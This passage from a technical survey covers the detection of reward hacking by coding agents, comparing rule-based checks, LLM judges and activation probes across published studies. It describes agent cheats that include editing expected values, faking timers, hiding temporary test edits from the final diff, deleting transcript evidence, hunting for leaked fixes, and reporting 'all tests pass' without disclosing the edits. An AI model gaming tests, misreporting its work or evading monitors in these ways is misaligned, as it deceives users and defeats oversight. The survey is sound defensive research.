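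Those figures are about solution lookup, and the effect on test edits could be smaller or larger. A written rule against changing existing tests also makes tampering easier to detect, because an agent that changes one anyway has clearly exceeded its permission, and nobody has to guess what the user would have allowed.

How much an agent investigates before editing a test is weaker evidence. An agent can fix an obvious typing mistake in a test without reading much code, and one that intends to tamper can easily open the function first. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent, compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and found that the amount of inspection before the first edit was nearly identical. The report didn't study tampering, but its result is a reason to give little weight to how many files an agent opened. It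 is more useful to check whether the agent had seen evidence that the test was wrong, such as documentation that contradicts the expected value.

A one-line edit is also weak evidence of tampering by itself, since correcting a mistyped expected value takes only one line. It is more suspicious when the new value is the one the failing run printed and nothing else in the log supports it. An agent can also hide one loosened assertion among many harmless changes in a wider edit.

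Disclosure tells the user that there is something to review, but it does not give the agent permission. A detector should check the agent's report against the logged events. In the bug-fix session, "All tests pass" is true but misleading. The same claim is unsupported if the last relevant run failed or the agent never ran the tests.

These features follow from the definition of tampering, and their error rates on real logs are unknown.

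### How often people change the test

Human developers also produce the fail, edit, pass pattern, and Labuschagne and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often. They found 1,381 cases in which a build passed, failed once, then passed again. They reran each failed build three times to find flaky tests, but many builds no longer worked because outside libraries had disappeared, which left 935 cases. The repeated runs gave different results in 120 of these (12.8%), so the researchers excluded them and studied how developers had resolved the other 815.

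Developers changed only the code in 58.7% of the 815 cases, only the tests in 19.3%, and both in 22.0%. To get their overall figures of 74% program bugs and 26% incorrect or obsolete tests, the researchers divided the mixed cases according to how many lines developers changed in each kind of file. The rule above matches only when the code stays the same, so 19.3% is a closer comparison than 26%.

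The rate also depends on what had changed just before the test failed. Regrouping the published percentages gives this table:

| Changed before the failure | Share of failures | Then fixed by code alone | Then fixed by tests alone | Then fixed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 58% | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| Tests only | 8% | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Code and tests | 34% | 36% | 28% | 36% |

When only the code had changed, developers resolved one failure in ten by changing tests alone. When only the tests had changed, they did so in almost half of cases, though that figure is based on only about 68 failures. A detector can use the commit history to tell which case applies. If `test_thousands_separator` had passed for two years and began to fail after a change to `parse_price`, editing only the test would be much more unusual than if someone had written the test that morning.

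The researchers also read the history of seven tests that had needed repair. One relied on a database that ignored case in email addresses, and it failed on a case-sensitive one. Another failed at random, and the developers disabled it after its second failure. A third belonged to a group of new tests that failed on their first run, and the developers fixed them by changing constants. In a log, this repair could look exactly like the bug-fix session.

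These percentages come from builds of shared repositories, with an average of 5.2 commits per build. An agent may run the tests dozens of times in one session, so its rate could be very different. Still, at these rates, a detector that treated every match as tampering would accuse many honest developers.

### Seven behaviours in one model's traces

*The Verification Horizon* looks beyond this pattern, describing the Qwen Team's automated review of Qwen-Turbo's training runs for seven behaviours, each with its own evidence in the log. The model passed 60.0% of all runs.

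| Behaviour | Typical evidence | Share of runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | Code that checks for a test's sample input or expected text | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | Searches of old commits, tags and stored objects | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code for the grader | Reasoning about hidden tests or how scoring works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
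| Tampering with the scoring machinery | Edits to test-runner settings, time limits, retries or test selection | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | Searches for the exact title or error message of the issue | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | Download of the change that fixed the original project | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' standard of correctness | Weaker assertions, new snapshots or skip markers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

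If agents tamper mostly when they are already stuck, the pass rates for tampering would be low even if tampering helped. The labels are also broader than the definition of test tampering used here. In the paper's example of tampering with the tests' standard, an agent instructed not to modify any tests created a new test file to reproduce the bug. This may have broken the user's instruction, but a new test does not weaken an existing one. In the example for scoring machinery, an agent planned to skip tests on library versions that lacked the necessary feature. The Qwen Team notes that reviewers must distinguish such changes from legitimate compatibility work. The 3.7% and 8.3% figures therefore probably include some harmless edits.

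The monitor that the Qwen Team then used in training reads the commands, network accesses, files opened and edited, and the final patch. Each pattern specifies what to look for in the log, why it is a risk and how to respond. A language model regularly reviews runs that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds a pattern for any new trick that keeps recurring. On the three SWE-bench variants, the share of runs that triggered the monitor fell from 37.8% to 1.3%.

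That fall is hard to interpret, because the monitor that penalized the model during training also produced the measurement afterwards. The model may have learned to cheat in ways that the patterns do not cover. The accompanying rise in cleanly solved tasks does suggest that it also solved more of them honestly. The listed patterns mostly concern access to existing solutions, so the result does not show how well a monitor can suppress edits to tests.

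### Attempts and effective attempts

A log can contain an attempt at cheating that had no effect on the result. The rubric in *FrogNano* separates whether the behaviour is present in the log from whether it could plausibly have changed the score. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader replaces certain test files with its own copies before running them, so weakening a test in one of those files is present but not effective. An edit that weakens a test in any other file survives and may be effective.

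A weakened test in a working repository normally stays weakened, but if the agent reversed the edit, a detector can report it as an attempt without flagging the finished code as unsafe.

The rubric also separates weakening a test from adapting it. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, a test required an error when a program asked for the minimum of no numbers. The correct fix removed that error, so an agent that rewrote the test to expect a value was adapting it correctly. To tell the two apart, the reviewer checks whether the correct fix would make the new assertion true. On a benchmark, the reviewer can use the original developers' solution for this check. In a company's repository, that solution does not exist yet, so the reviewer has to rely on the user's request.

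Some cases remained unclear even with a reference solution. In about five judgements, the agent had made a genuine but wrong fix and then changed the test's expected value to match it, leaving the test as strict as before. These agents may have misunderstood the task, though such an edit can still count as tampering.

Kim, Shi and colleagues applied the rubric in two stages. Simple rules first searched the commands, test edits and success claims in 2,499 runs and flagged 546. A judge then confirmed 31 of these, so the rules had a precision of 5.7%. Most false alarms came from ordinary work, such as reading old commits to find when a bug appeared or adding a test for a new fix. The rules covered many kinds of cheating, so the precision of the fail, edit, pass rule may differ, but the result is a reason not to rely on any such rule alone.

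The paper's totals are inconsistent. The 31 confirmed cases are 1.2% of the runs, while other passages put attempts at 2.5% and 3.07%. The paper also reports that no attempt was effective, but it includes an example labelled as a confirmed effective case, in which the agent downloaded the original fix and submitted nearly the same change. The evidence supports a rough attempt rate of 1% to 3%, but not the claim that no attempt succeeded.

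Blocking a shortcut can reduce successes without reducing attempts. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off network access on one benchmark, the share of runs in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next successfully used a shortcut fell from 79.2% to 34.0%, but the share in which it attempted one stayed at about 90%. Counting only successes would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had become much more honest.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied attempts in an environment built to make them fail. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, each worked three times on 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the repository but not change it, and had no network access. Gui also removed all later commits, so the repository did not contain the real fix.

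Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the agent used ordinary version-control commands to look for later versions of the project. At the second, it searched the repository's internal storage for deleted commits. At the highest, it searched the rest of the disk for another copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui did not count cases where an agent came across later commits while browsing the history normally or reproduced the fix from its training data.

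Nearly every model tried at least one of these, and attempts appeared on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks were small ones, correcting a malformed email address and adding a file type to a list. Opus 4.8 was recorded only searching installed packages during a task about a broken build, and Gui considers that search ordinary engineering.

In one run, a DeepSeek model working on a Linux bug wrote that the setup looked like a benchmark and that the repository might still contain the fix. Only the log showed that it searched the stored history, tried the network and looked for a second copy of Linux on the disk. After finding nothing, it worked out a plan from the code it had.

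The agents could not edit files, so the study provides evidence about searching for answers but not about test tampering. It records which behaviours appeared across each set of three runs, so it does not give a rate per run. The most severe category is broad enough to include listing installed libraries, which a programmer might have good reason to do when working on an operating system. Gui argues that models learned these searches in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

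## Language models as judges of a trace

A rule can detect that an agent changed `test_thousands_separator` between a failing run and a passing one, but it can't infer that the user's sentence about moving to Germany permits the change. A language model judge can try to, because it reads the user's request together with the evidence.

### What a judge reads and returns

A developer who builds a judge writes a prompt with four parts: the task the agent received, the evidence of what it did, a definition of cheating, and a format for the answer. METR uses a prompt of this kind to check its own evaluations of AI models. It asks for a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating) and a reason. Rewriting existing tests to make them easier to pass counts as cheating, and adding new tests does not. For the bug-fix session in the shop, a good answer would be:

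```json
{
  "reason": "The user said prices were wrong. The agent left parse_price alone and changed the expected value from 1299.00 to 1.0, which is what the faulty function returns.",
  "score": 10
}
```

The developer sets a threshold, say 7, and flags every trace that reaches it. A lower threshold can catch more cheats and raise more false alarms, but METR's judges rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so moving the threshold often changes little. METR also tried collecting several yes-or-no votes and using the share of yes votes as the score, but this was expensive and no better in early tests.

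METR cuts traces into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each, so the judge always has the task. Chunking can still separate related events. If the price test fails in one chunk and the agent edits its expected value in a later one, the judge never gets both events together.

Gabor and colleagues gave their judge only the problem statement and the agent's final solution. That is enough to recognise hardcoding but not to detect an edited test file, so they used a separate check for test edits.

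The definition of cheating also affects the judge's verdict. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, told their judge that an agent must never modify tests and that it should answer "cheating" when unsure. This suits a benchmark whose instructions forbid edits to tests. In the shop example, a judge given the same prompt would wrongly flag the agent that updated the tests for decimal commas, as the user had asked.

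Kim and colleagues gave the judge they used after their simple rules nearly the opposite instruction, telling it that most candidates were false positives and that it should reject those. Either instruction can be sensible, but error rates measured with one are weak evidence of the error rates with the other.

### Combining several judges

Suppose two judges each catch 80% of cheats and flag 5% of honest runs, and their errors are independent. Flagging a trace when either judge flags it catches 96% of cheats and flags 9.75% of honest runs. Requiring both judges to flag it catches 64% of cheats and flags only 0.25% of honest runs. Gabor and colleagues wanted to miss as little as possible, so they sent a case to a human reviewer if any of five judges flagged it.

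Real judges share many of their mistakes, which makes combining them less useful than this calculation suggests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found that the three best judges agreed on 90.9% of traces, while three runs of the same model agreed 90.1% of the time. Adding a second model therefore provided about as much new information as rerunning the first.

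Two judge models can agree with each other and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases that people had also labelled, each model matched the human answer in only 19. The two models agreed on 23 of those cases, and matched the human answer in 18 of the 23. *BAITBENCH* treats this comparison as an audit of disagreements rather than an estimate of accuracy.

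### Where the right answers come from

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need to know which traces contain cheating. They have found this out by reading traces, telling models to cheat, setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly, and having a model invent traces. Each method has its own errors.

Gabor and colleagues manually reviewed the 27 problems that a judge or another check had flagged, spot-checked some of the rest and assumed that the remainder were honest. A cheat that every detector missed would therefore count as honest work, so their figures may understate how much the judges missed.

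METR's MALT dataset, released in October 2025, is much larger, with 10,919 traces from 21 models on 403 tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 innocent. Most of the other reviewed traces are staged examples of deliberate underperformance, and only 103 show a model cheating without a prompt to do so. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed traces are innocent but expects about 490 of these labels, or 6%, to be wrong. If all of those traces contained cheating, a perfect judge would flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR therefore tested its judges only on reviewed traces.

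The 103 natural cases are not a random sample of cheating. METR found them through unusual scores, automated classification and searches for words such as "hack" and "cheating", all of which favour obvious cases. OpenAI's o3 model alone produced more than 40 of them.

METR had little success producing more examples by telling models to cheat, but *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 successful hacks on 331 tasks by instructing agents to pass each task's checks without solving the task as intended. It also collected 2,352 honest solutions from agents that had not received the instruction. A language model classified the traces and people checked only some of them, so testing another judge on this dataset partly measures whether the two judges agree.

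A judge's labels can still be good. In a blind check described in *hacktrace* (2026), an annotator from outside the research team agreed with the final labels on all 40 sampled cases of hardcoding where agents could only read the tests. Where agents could also edit the tests, the annotator agreed with the labels on 88% of 25 cases of hardcoding and similar shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty by using impossible tasks. Suppose a task description requires `parse_price` to return 1299.00 for "1,299.00", and the researchers change the expected value in the test to 1300.00, so that a correct function fails. They instruct the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test contradicts it. If the agent passes, it has either changed the test or written code that contradicts the description.

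ImpossibleBench has two versions of each task: a "one-off" version, with one wrong expected value in the tests, and a "conflicting" version, in which two assertions require different results for the same input. A language model altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems. For SWE-bench, the researchers then discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the altered tests still passed with either the original fix or no fix at all.

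A pass on such a task is strong evidence of a violation, but a failure doesn't prove the agent was honest, since it may have tried to cheat and failed. Gabor and colleagues also object that many passes come from correcting a wrong test, which is arguably helpful. For example, an agent that changes 1300.00 back to 1299.00 disobeys an instruction but corrects the test.

Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 invent conversations between a user and an agent, covering 54 kinds of hack as well as innocent behaviour that looked similar. Three software engineers reviewed these traces and accepted about 81%. The dataset, TRACE, has 517 traces, of which 249 are innocent. It includes hacks that rarely appear in real logs, but one model wrote every trace, and some of the 54 kinds, such as padding code with comments, have little to do with test tampering.

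### How many cheats judges catch

| Study and material | Judge | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, contest problems | GPT-5 | 10 of 12 | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, contest problems | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 86% to 89% | Unknown |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% to 50% | Unknown |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4 | 57% to 65% | Unknown |
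| METR, software and research tasks | GPT-5 | 87% | 5% |
| Bercovich and colleagues, terminal tasks with the agent's reasoning removed | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 5% |

The researchers chose the 5% thresholds. METR picked 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. GPT-5's AUROC on the same data was 0.96.

These rows differ partly because their tasks and labels differ. Comparing results within Zhong and colleagues' study is more informative because the judges and the prompt stayed the same. Sonnet 4 did far worse on SWE-bench, where agents work on repositories with many files. This result is directly relevant to test tampering because Claude models cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by modifying tests.

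The judge missed one case in Django, a web framework. The task was to stop using two outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement when a user supplied both. The agent wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". The judge accepted the explanation, even though its prompt listed that excuse as a possible sign of cheating. Better instructions alone may therefore not solve the problem. With the same prompt, Opus 4's detection rate was about 15 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4's.

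The judges in the table are now old. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a current one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. The agents were Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which together produced 55 cheats and 202 honest passes. The judge caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged five of the honest passes (2.5%).

Ghosh also varied the evidence given to the judge, which caught all 55 cheats whether it read the full record of tool calls, only the agent's final report, or the report with a list of changed files. The report was enough because Ghosh had asked the agents what they had changed and why, and every cheating agent admitted that its code handled one test input specially. Before Ghosh asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned this in any of their 52 cheats. Asking for a report is easy, but a judge that reads nothing else depends on the agent's honesty.

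In all 55 cases, the agent had written code to fit the faulty test, and none of the final repositories contained an edited test. Ghosh therefore added 140 scripted cheats, some of which edited the test through an encoded script or replaced the test file with a link to another file. The judge also caught all of these and flagged none of 20 innocent decoys. These results are encouraging for short tasks, but they don't show that current judges have overcome the difficulty with large repositories. The judge also came from the same family of models as the agents.

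### Judges and simpler checks on the same runs

Gabor and colleagues compared language-model judges with two simpler detectors. Agents worked on 154 contest problems in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, a test script and most of the test cases. The researchers held back the rest, up to 30%. One detector flagged any change to the test files, and the other flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

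Most of the changes to test files were harmless. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both numbers), always after writing a correct solution. The researchers think its training had taught it to clean up test files it had written itself. In one other run, Gemini removed the time limit from the script after a failure. They counted this as reward hacking, although the solution also passed the original script.

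The held-out tests were more useful, but they flagged some honest solutions and missed some shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed the held-out tests too. Claude also hard-coded some answers and still failed the visible tests.

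GPT-5 made only one mistake on the 145 ordinary problems, flagging a legitimate solution with an adjustable setting. Its other errors were on nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests. Both of its misses involved one wrong test case. The judge never received the test cases, so an answer written to match the wrong one could look like an ordinary error. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on the ordinary problems, but with only 12 cheats in the data, the ranking of the better judges means little.

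Ghosh's fixed rules flagged as many honest runs as the judge did, but caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, about half as many as the judge. One rule searched the solution for values copied from the tests. It missed special cases written in another form, such as returning zero whenever every input is zero. A judge can detect that such a condition has no basis in the task.

### When the agent's reasoning is missing

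Some model providers don't release an agent's written reasoning, so an operator who wants to keep it may not be able to. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much this weakens detection by preparing three versions of each hack's trace. The first was the original. For the second, a language model removed the instruction to cheat and rewrote the agent's messages so that they no longer mentioned hacking. The third kept only the tool calls and their outputs. GPT-5.4 then scored every trace for suspicion from 0 to 1.

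| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Rewritten messages | 0.95 | 62% |
| Tool calls and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

AUROC falls only slightly, while the share of hacks caught falls by almost half. AUROC changes less because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use. The detection rate at an acceptable false-positive rate is therefore a better basis for choosing a judge.

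The fall from 82% to 44% overstates the value of reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns, who trained a small classifier on the dataset, point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) that the original traces still contain the instruction to cheat. A program that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on these traces, the same as the judge. The fairer comparison is between 62% and 44%.

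Even the 62% is uncertain. Belenky and colleagues found that about a third of the rewritten traces still seemed to mention the agent's assignment to cheat. When they removed these and repeated the test on 442 traces, using the same model and published prompt, the judge caught 71%. It is unclear why the rate rose, though the sample was smaller and the original software for running the judge is not public.

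The 44% may not hold in practice. The average suspicion score of the honest runs is identical in all three conditions, which suggests that the researchers removed the reasoning only from the hacks. In real use, a judge without access to reasoning would not see it for honest runs either, and the scores of those runs could change too.

METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, although it had few suitable traces. Ghosh's judge caught every cheat without the agents' private reasoning. How much the reasoning helps probably depends on how obvious the cheat is from the code. In Terminal Wrench, rewriting the messages hurt detection most for hacks that resemble normal work, such as a crude method that happens to pass. A change from 1299.00 to 1.0 is visible in the diff, so a judge should need the reasoning less to find that edit than to learn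 why the agent made it.

### One trace or several

Deshpande and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it can compare traces. They gave models either one trace at a time or a group of five or ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single traces and 63% on groups.

The paper calls this score a detection rate and describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the score as the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked traces and one for innocent ones. Because the two kinds of trace are almost equally common, flipping a coin would score about 50%. A judge can score lower than that by calling nearly everything innocent. Claude Opus 4.5 leaned heavily toward innocent verdicts, raising no false alarms but missing very many hacks. It also gained the most from comparing traces, improving by 34 percentage points in groups of ten.

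Judges did better when more of the traces in a group were free of hacks, probably because a hack then stands out. Groups are easy to assemble in training, where a model attempts the same task many times. A developer in a company usually has only one session to check, so the results for single traces are more relevant. Comparing that session with earlier honest ones from the same repository might help, but the study used only invented traces.

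When judges detected a hack, they were best at identifying its type if it involved modified tests, code aimed at particular tests or inflated coverage. They did much worse with leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of coding style.

### Cheats that judges miss

Deshpande and colleagues read samples of the judges' reasoning to find out why they missed hacks. Some judges excused the agent because the user in the trace had accepted the work. But a user who thanks the agent after reading "all tests pass" has not approved an edit that the agent never mentioned. Judges also excused agents that were open about what they had done, although disclosing a hack does not make it allowed. They also mistook fake solutions for poor engineering.

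Judges can miss plain evidence too. In one of METR's traces, an agent that had to make a program run faster replaced the clock function so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. The agent left a comment describing the trick. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the trace 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

Other cheats do not appear in the evidence the judge reads. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 replaced the impossible assertion with `pass`, which does nothing, ran the tests and then restored the original line, so the final diff showed no sign of the change. A trace can also lack the evidence if the agent can edit it. In a scripted demonstration, an agent sent out a secret password and then deleted the tool calls that showed this from its own transcript. A simple keyword-based judge read the transcript and found nothing wrong. Sonnet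 5.5 had the same opportunity in 40 runs and never edited its transcript. Storing the trace where the agent cannot write to it removes this risk.

Tampering can also happen after the agent's session ends. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a program to plan a simulated robot's movements. The program contained a function that rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which let nearly any movement pass. The description changed only when the grader ran the program, so a judge can catch this kind of tampering only by working out what the submitted code will do.

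Zheng and colleagues also tested whether detectors could distinguish agents that had exploited a weakness in a task from agents that had only worked on a task with one. A detector that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time. Their own system, which also used records from the software running the benchmark, was right 96% of the time. The contrast with Ghosh's perfect score shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the cases. Code that singles out one test input is much easier to recognise than a copied answer that looks like the agent's own work.

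### Innocent work that judges flag

Several apparent false alarms turned out to be real misconduct. Zhong and colleagues read some of the traces that their judges had flagged on ordinary tasks and found that most contained cheating. Ghosh's judge flagged five honest runs. In three, the agent had written code to fit a test that accidentally contradicted the task, and in the other two it had tried to install a package without network access.

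Other flags were mistakes. In Gabor and colleagues' study, one problem's tests required a number of decimal places that varied from case to case without any rule. Claude calculated the correct results and then adjusted their format to match the known cases. GPT-5 flagged this as reward hacking, but the reviewers disagreed because the program had solved the problem.

Judges may also react to suspicious language. Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score traces for suspicion. The median score was 0.94 for agents that had been told to cheat but had not succeeded in cheating, and 0.05 for agents that had never been told to cheat. Some agents in the first group may have tried to cheat and failed, which would justify a high score, but others solved the task properly. A company whose engineers often discuss exploits or test security tools could get many false alarms of this kind.

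None of these studies measures how often a judge would flag the decimal-comma session. Their honest runs come mostly from tasks in which the agent had no reason to change an existing test or was told not to. TRACE includes innocent traces designed to look suspicious, and its three best judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of them, but those traces are invented. Estimating the false-positive rate in a working repository would require real sessions in which users asked for changes that made old tests obsolete.

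## Classifiers trained on traces and on the agent's internal states

A judge needs a language-model call for every trace. The alternative is to turn each trace into a list of numbers and train a small classifier on labeled examples. Scoring a new trace then takes only some arithmetic.

### From a trace to a score

The numbers can be simple features of the trace. Suppose a classifier for the shop uses two: *a* is 1 if the agent changed an expected value, and *c* is 1 if it changed the function under test. Otherwise they are 0. The classifier calculates

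z = 4a − 3c − 2 and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where *p* is the estimated probability of tampering. This method is called logistic regression. Training picks the weights (the ones here are invented) so that *p* is high for the labelled cheats and low for the honest traces. In the bug-fix session, the agent changed only the expected value, so z = 2 and p = 0.88. In the decimal-comma session, it changed both, so z = −1 and p = 0.27. But an agent that tampered with the test and also made a pointless edit to the function would get 0.27 too.

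Someone has to think of such features in advance. An embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a neural network computes from a text, avoids this. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts that are alike in some chosen respect. A linear probe is a weighted sum, like the one above, of the numbers a network computes internally. The network itself stays fixed.

### A probe on whole traces

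Belenky and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter network for 15 hours on a laptop to turn each trace into an embedding of 128 numbers. Each training trace had three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it did so by hacking, and whether its prompt had told it to hack. Training pushed the embeddings of two traces apart in proportion to how many labels they differed on. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear probe to predict the hacking label from the embeddings.

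The training and test data came from 7,114 Terminal Wrench traces, about a third of them hacks, and shared no tasks. On 442 test traces, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 and caught 91% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-5.4, judging the same traces, reached 0.951 and caught 71%. The probe caught 83% on a harder test set that also included traces from agents that had been told to hack but had not earned a reward by hacking.

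The researchers estimate that a judge call costs about one US cent and running the probe costs about a ten-thousandth of that. They did not measure either cost, and the estimate compares a commercial price for the judge with the price of a laptop's electricity for the probe.

The probe's lead over the judge may be partly an artefact of the data. Only the hack traces had rewritten messages, so a trained classifier could learn to recognise the rewording, while a judge that never saw the labels could not.

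When the researchers removed the agents' written messages, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62 and it caught only 9% of hacks. A new network trained without those messages reached 0.76 and caught 23%, mostly by detecting commands that searched for the checking program. Both results are consistent with the rewording explanation, but they would also occur if the agents' reasoning were simply informative.

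### Labelling attempts separately from successes

Belenky and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack only if it earned the reward, so failed attempts could enter the training data as negative examples. The experiments in *hacktrace* show how damaging this labeling can be.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked on contest problems with one solution file and one test file. It had up to three turns and received the test results after each failed one. In one setting it could edit the tests, and in the other it could edit only the solution. This produced 173,561 traces, each with two labels:

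- The attempt label is 1 if the final files contain a tampered test, hard-coded answers, special treatment of the visible inputs or another way around the tests.
- The success label is 1 if the attempt label is 1 and the work also passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

The rubric in *FrogNano* similarly distinguishes attempted cheating from successful cheating. If an agent deletes `test_thousands_separator` but another price test still fails, the agent has attempted to cheat without succeeding.

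GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the traces. A rule labelled the rest innocent because they failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. In the blind check, the annotator agreed with the labels on 97% of the 305 sampled traces, and on 93% of the 60 that GPT-5.4 had labelled as test tampering.

The training data with editable tests contained 11,003 attempts to cheat, of which only 294 succeeded. Labelling by success therefore marks 97% of the attempts as honest. Detectors trained on those labels had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for recognising attempts, and most were below 0.5, so they usually gave honest traces the higher score. The same types of detector trained on the attempt labels had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. The gap was much smaller with read-only tests, where 79% of attempts in the training data succeeded.

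Detectors trained on cheating attempts were usually worse at identifying successful cheats, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.82, compared with 0.74 to 0.99 for detectors trained on successes. An operator who mainly wants to know whether the finished code is broken would do better to run held-out tests.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) have a different labelling problem in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Their labels record which version wrote a text, not whether the text contains reward hacking, so the classifier could succeed by recognising side effects of the extra training. *hacktrace* avoids this by comparing cheating and honest traces from the same model on the same problem.

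### What the internal states add

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called its internal state or activations. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. The model computes these states anyway, so a monitor only has to copy them.

The main probe in *hacktrace* joins the states from layers 18 and 24 and rescales them to give a list *h* for each token. It then calculates

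u = w · h + b

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The score for the trace is the average of the eight highest values of *u*, so a long stretch of honest code does not dilute one suspicious line.

The full monitor adds this score to two others from the internal states and a fourth from a logistic regression on 22 features of the final files. Fifteen of these describe changes to the tests, such as the number of deleted cases. The other seven describe the solution, including how many of the visible tests' expected answers appear in it.

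Agents cheat more on some problems than on others, so a detector could score well just by recognising those problems. The researchers therefore calculated the AUROC separately for each of the 239 test problems that had both cheating and honest traces, and averaged the results.

| Detector | Added time | AUROC, all problems | AUROC, editable tests | Caught at 1% false positives, editable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
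| File features only | 1.2 ms | 0.985 | 0.991 | 93% |
| Internal states only, main probe | 3.2 ms | 0.987 | 0.981 | 71% |
| Full monitor | 8.4 ms | 0.997 | 0.996 | 98% |
| Probe after a question about honesty | 30.8 ms | 0.993 | 0.990 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 35.7 ms | 0.785 | 0.672 | 6% |

For the honesty question, the monitor gives the model its final files, asks whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the internal state at that point. This requires another pass through the model.

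File features alone account for most of the performance in detecting test tampering. The agent's internal states help more when the tests are read-only, where the main probe scores 0.997 and the file features score 0.973. They also help when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on editable tests, the full monitor caught 74% of cheats, while the file features caught 45%.

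The file features probably have an unfair advantage here. Fifteen of them come from a comparison of the old and new tests, which the judge that assigned the labels also received. Some of those 15 also distinguish test cases that the researchers had planted from the official ones, which would be impossible in a company's repository.

The 8.4 ms is about a third of the time the model took to write a single token. The researchers measured it on a high-end GPU handling one request at a time, so it may differ on a busy server. *MCAIR* (2026), which monitors agents for unfaithful answers, found a far larger speed gap between probe and judge than the table shows. Scoring the captured states took 0.12 to 0.18 ms, while a call to an external judge model took one to three seconds.

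Probes can also read internal states while the agent is still writing. The main probe in *hacktrace* had an AUROC of 0.917 halfway through the final turn and 0.949 after three-quarters of it. An operator could in principle stop an edit before the agent completes it. But *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) found that strong reward-hacking activity in an agent's internal states did not by itself determine whether its next action would be an exploit.

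### Unprompted cheating

The prompts in *hacktrace* told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In the read-only setting, they even told it that printing the expected answers would count as success. Cheating rates under these prompts are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, so *hacktrace* also tested the detectors, without retraining, on traces from more neutral prompts.

With read-only tests and a neutral prompt, the agent cheated in 37 of 4,000 runs (0.9%). Detectors that used internal states caught 70% to 87% of these cheats and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest runs. With editable tests and only the "by any means" phrase removed from the prompt, the agent still cheated in 19.5% of runs. The detectors caught 76% to 96% of these cheats but flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of honest runs, at a threshold that had flagged 1% on the main test set.

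Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied cheating that emerged during training. Their model, Qwen3-4B, learned to overwrite the function that ran its tests, without any instruction to cheat. A probe trained on examples from the same environment reached an AUROC of 0.983. One trained on general examples of deception, such as lying and flattery, reached 0.84:

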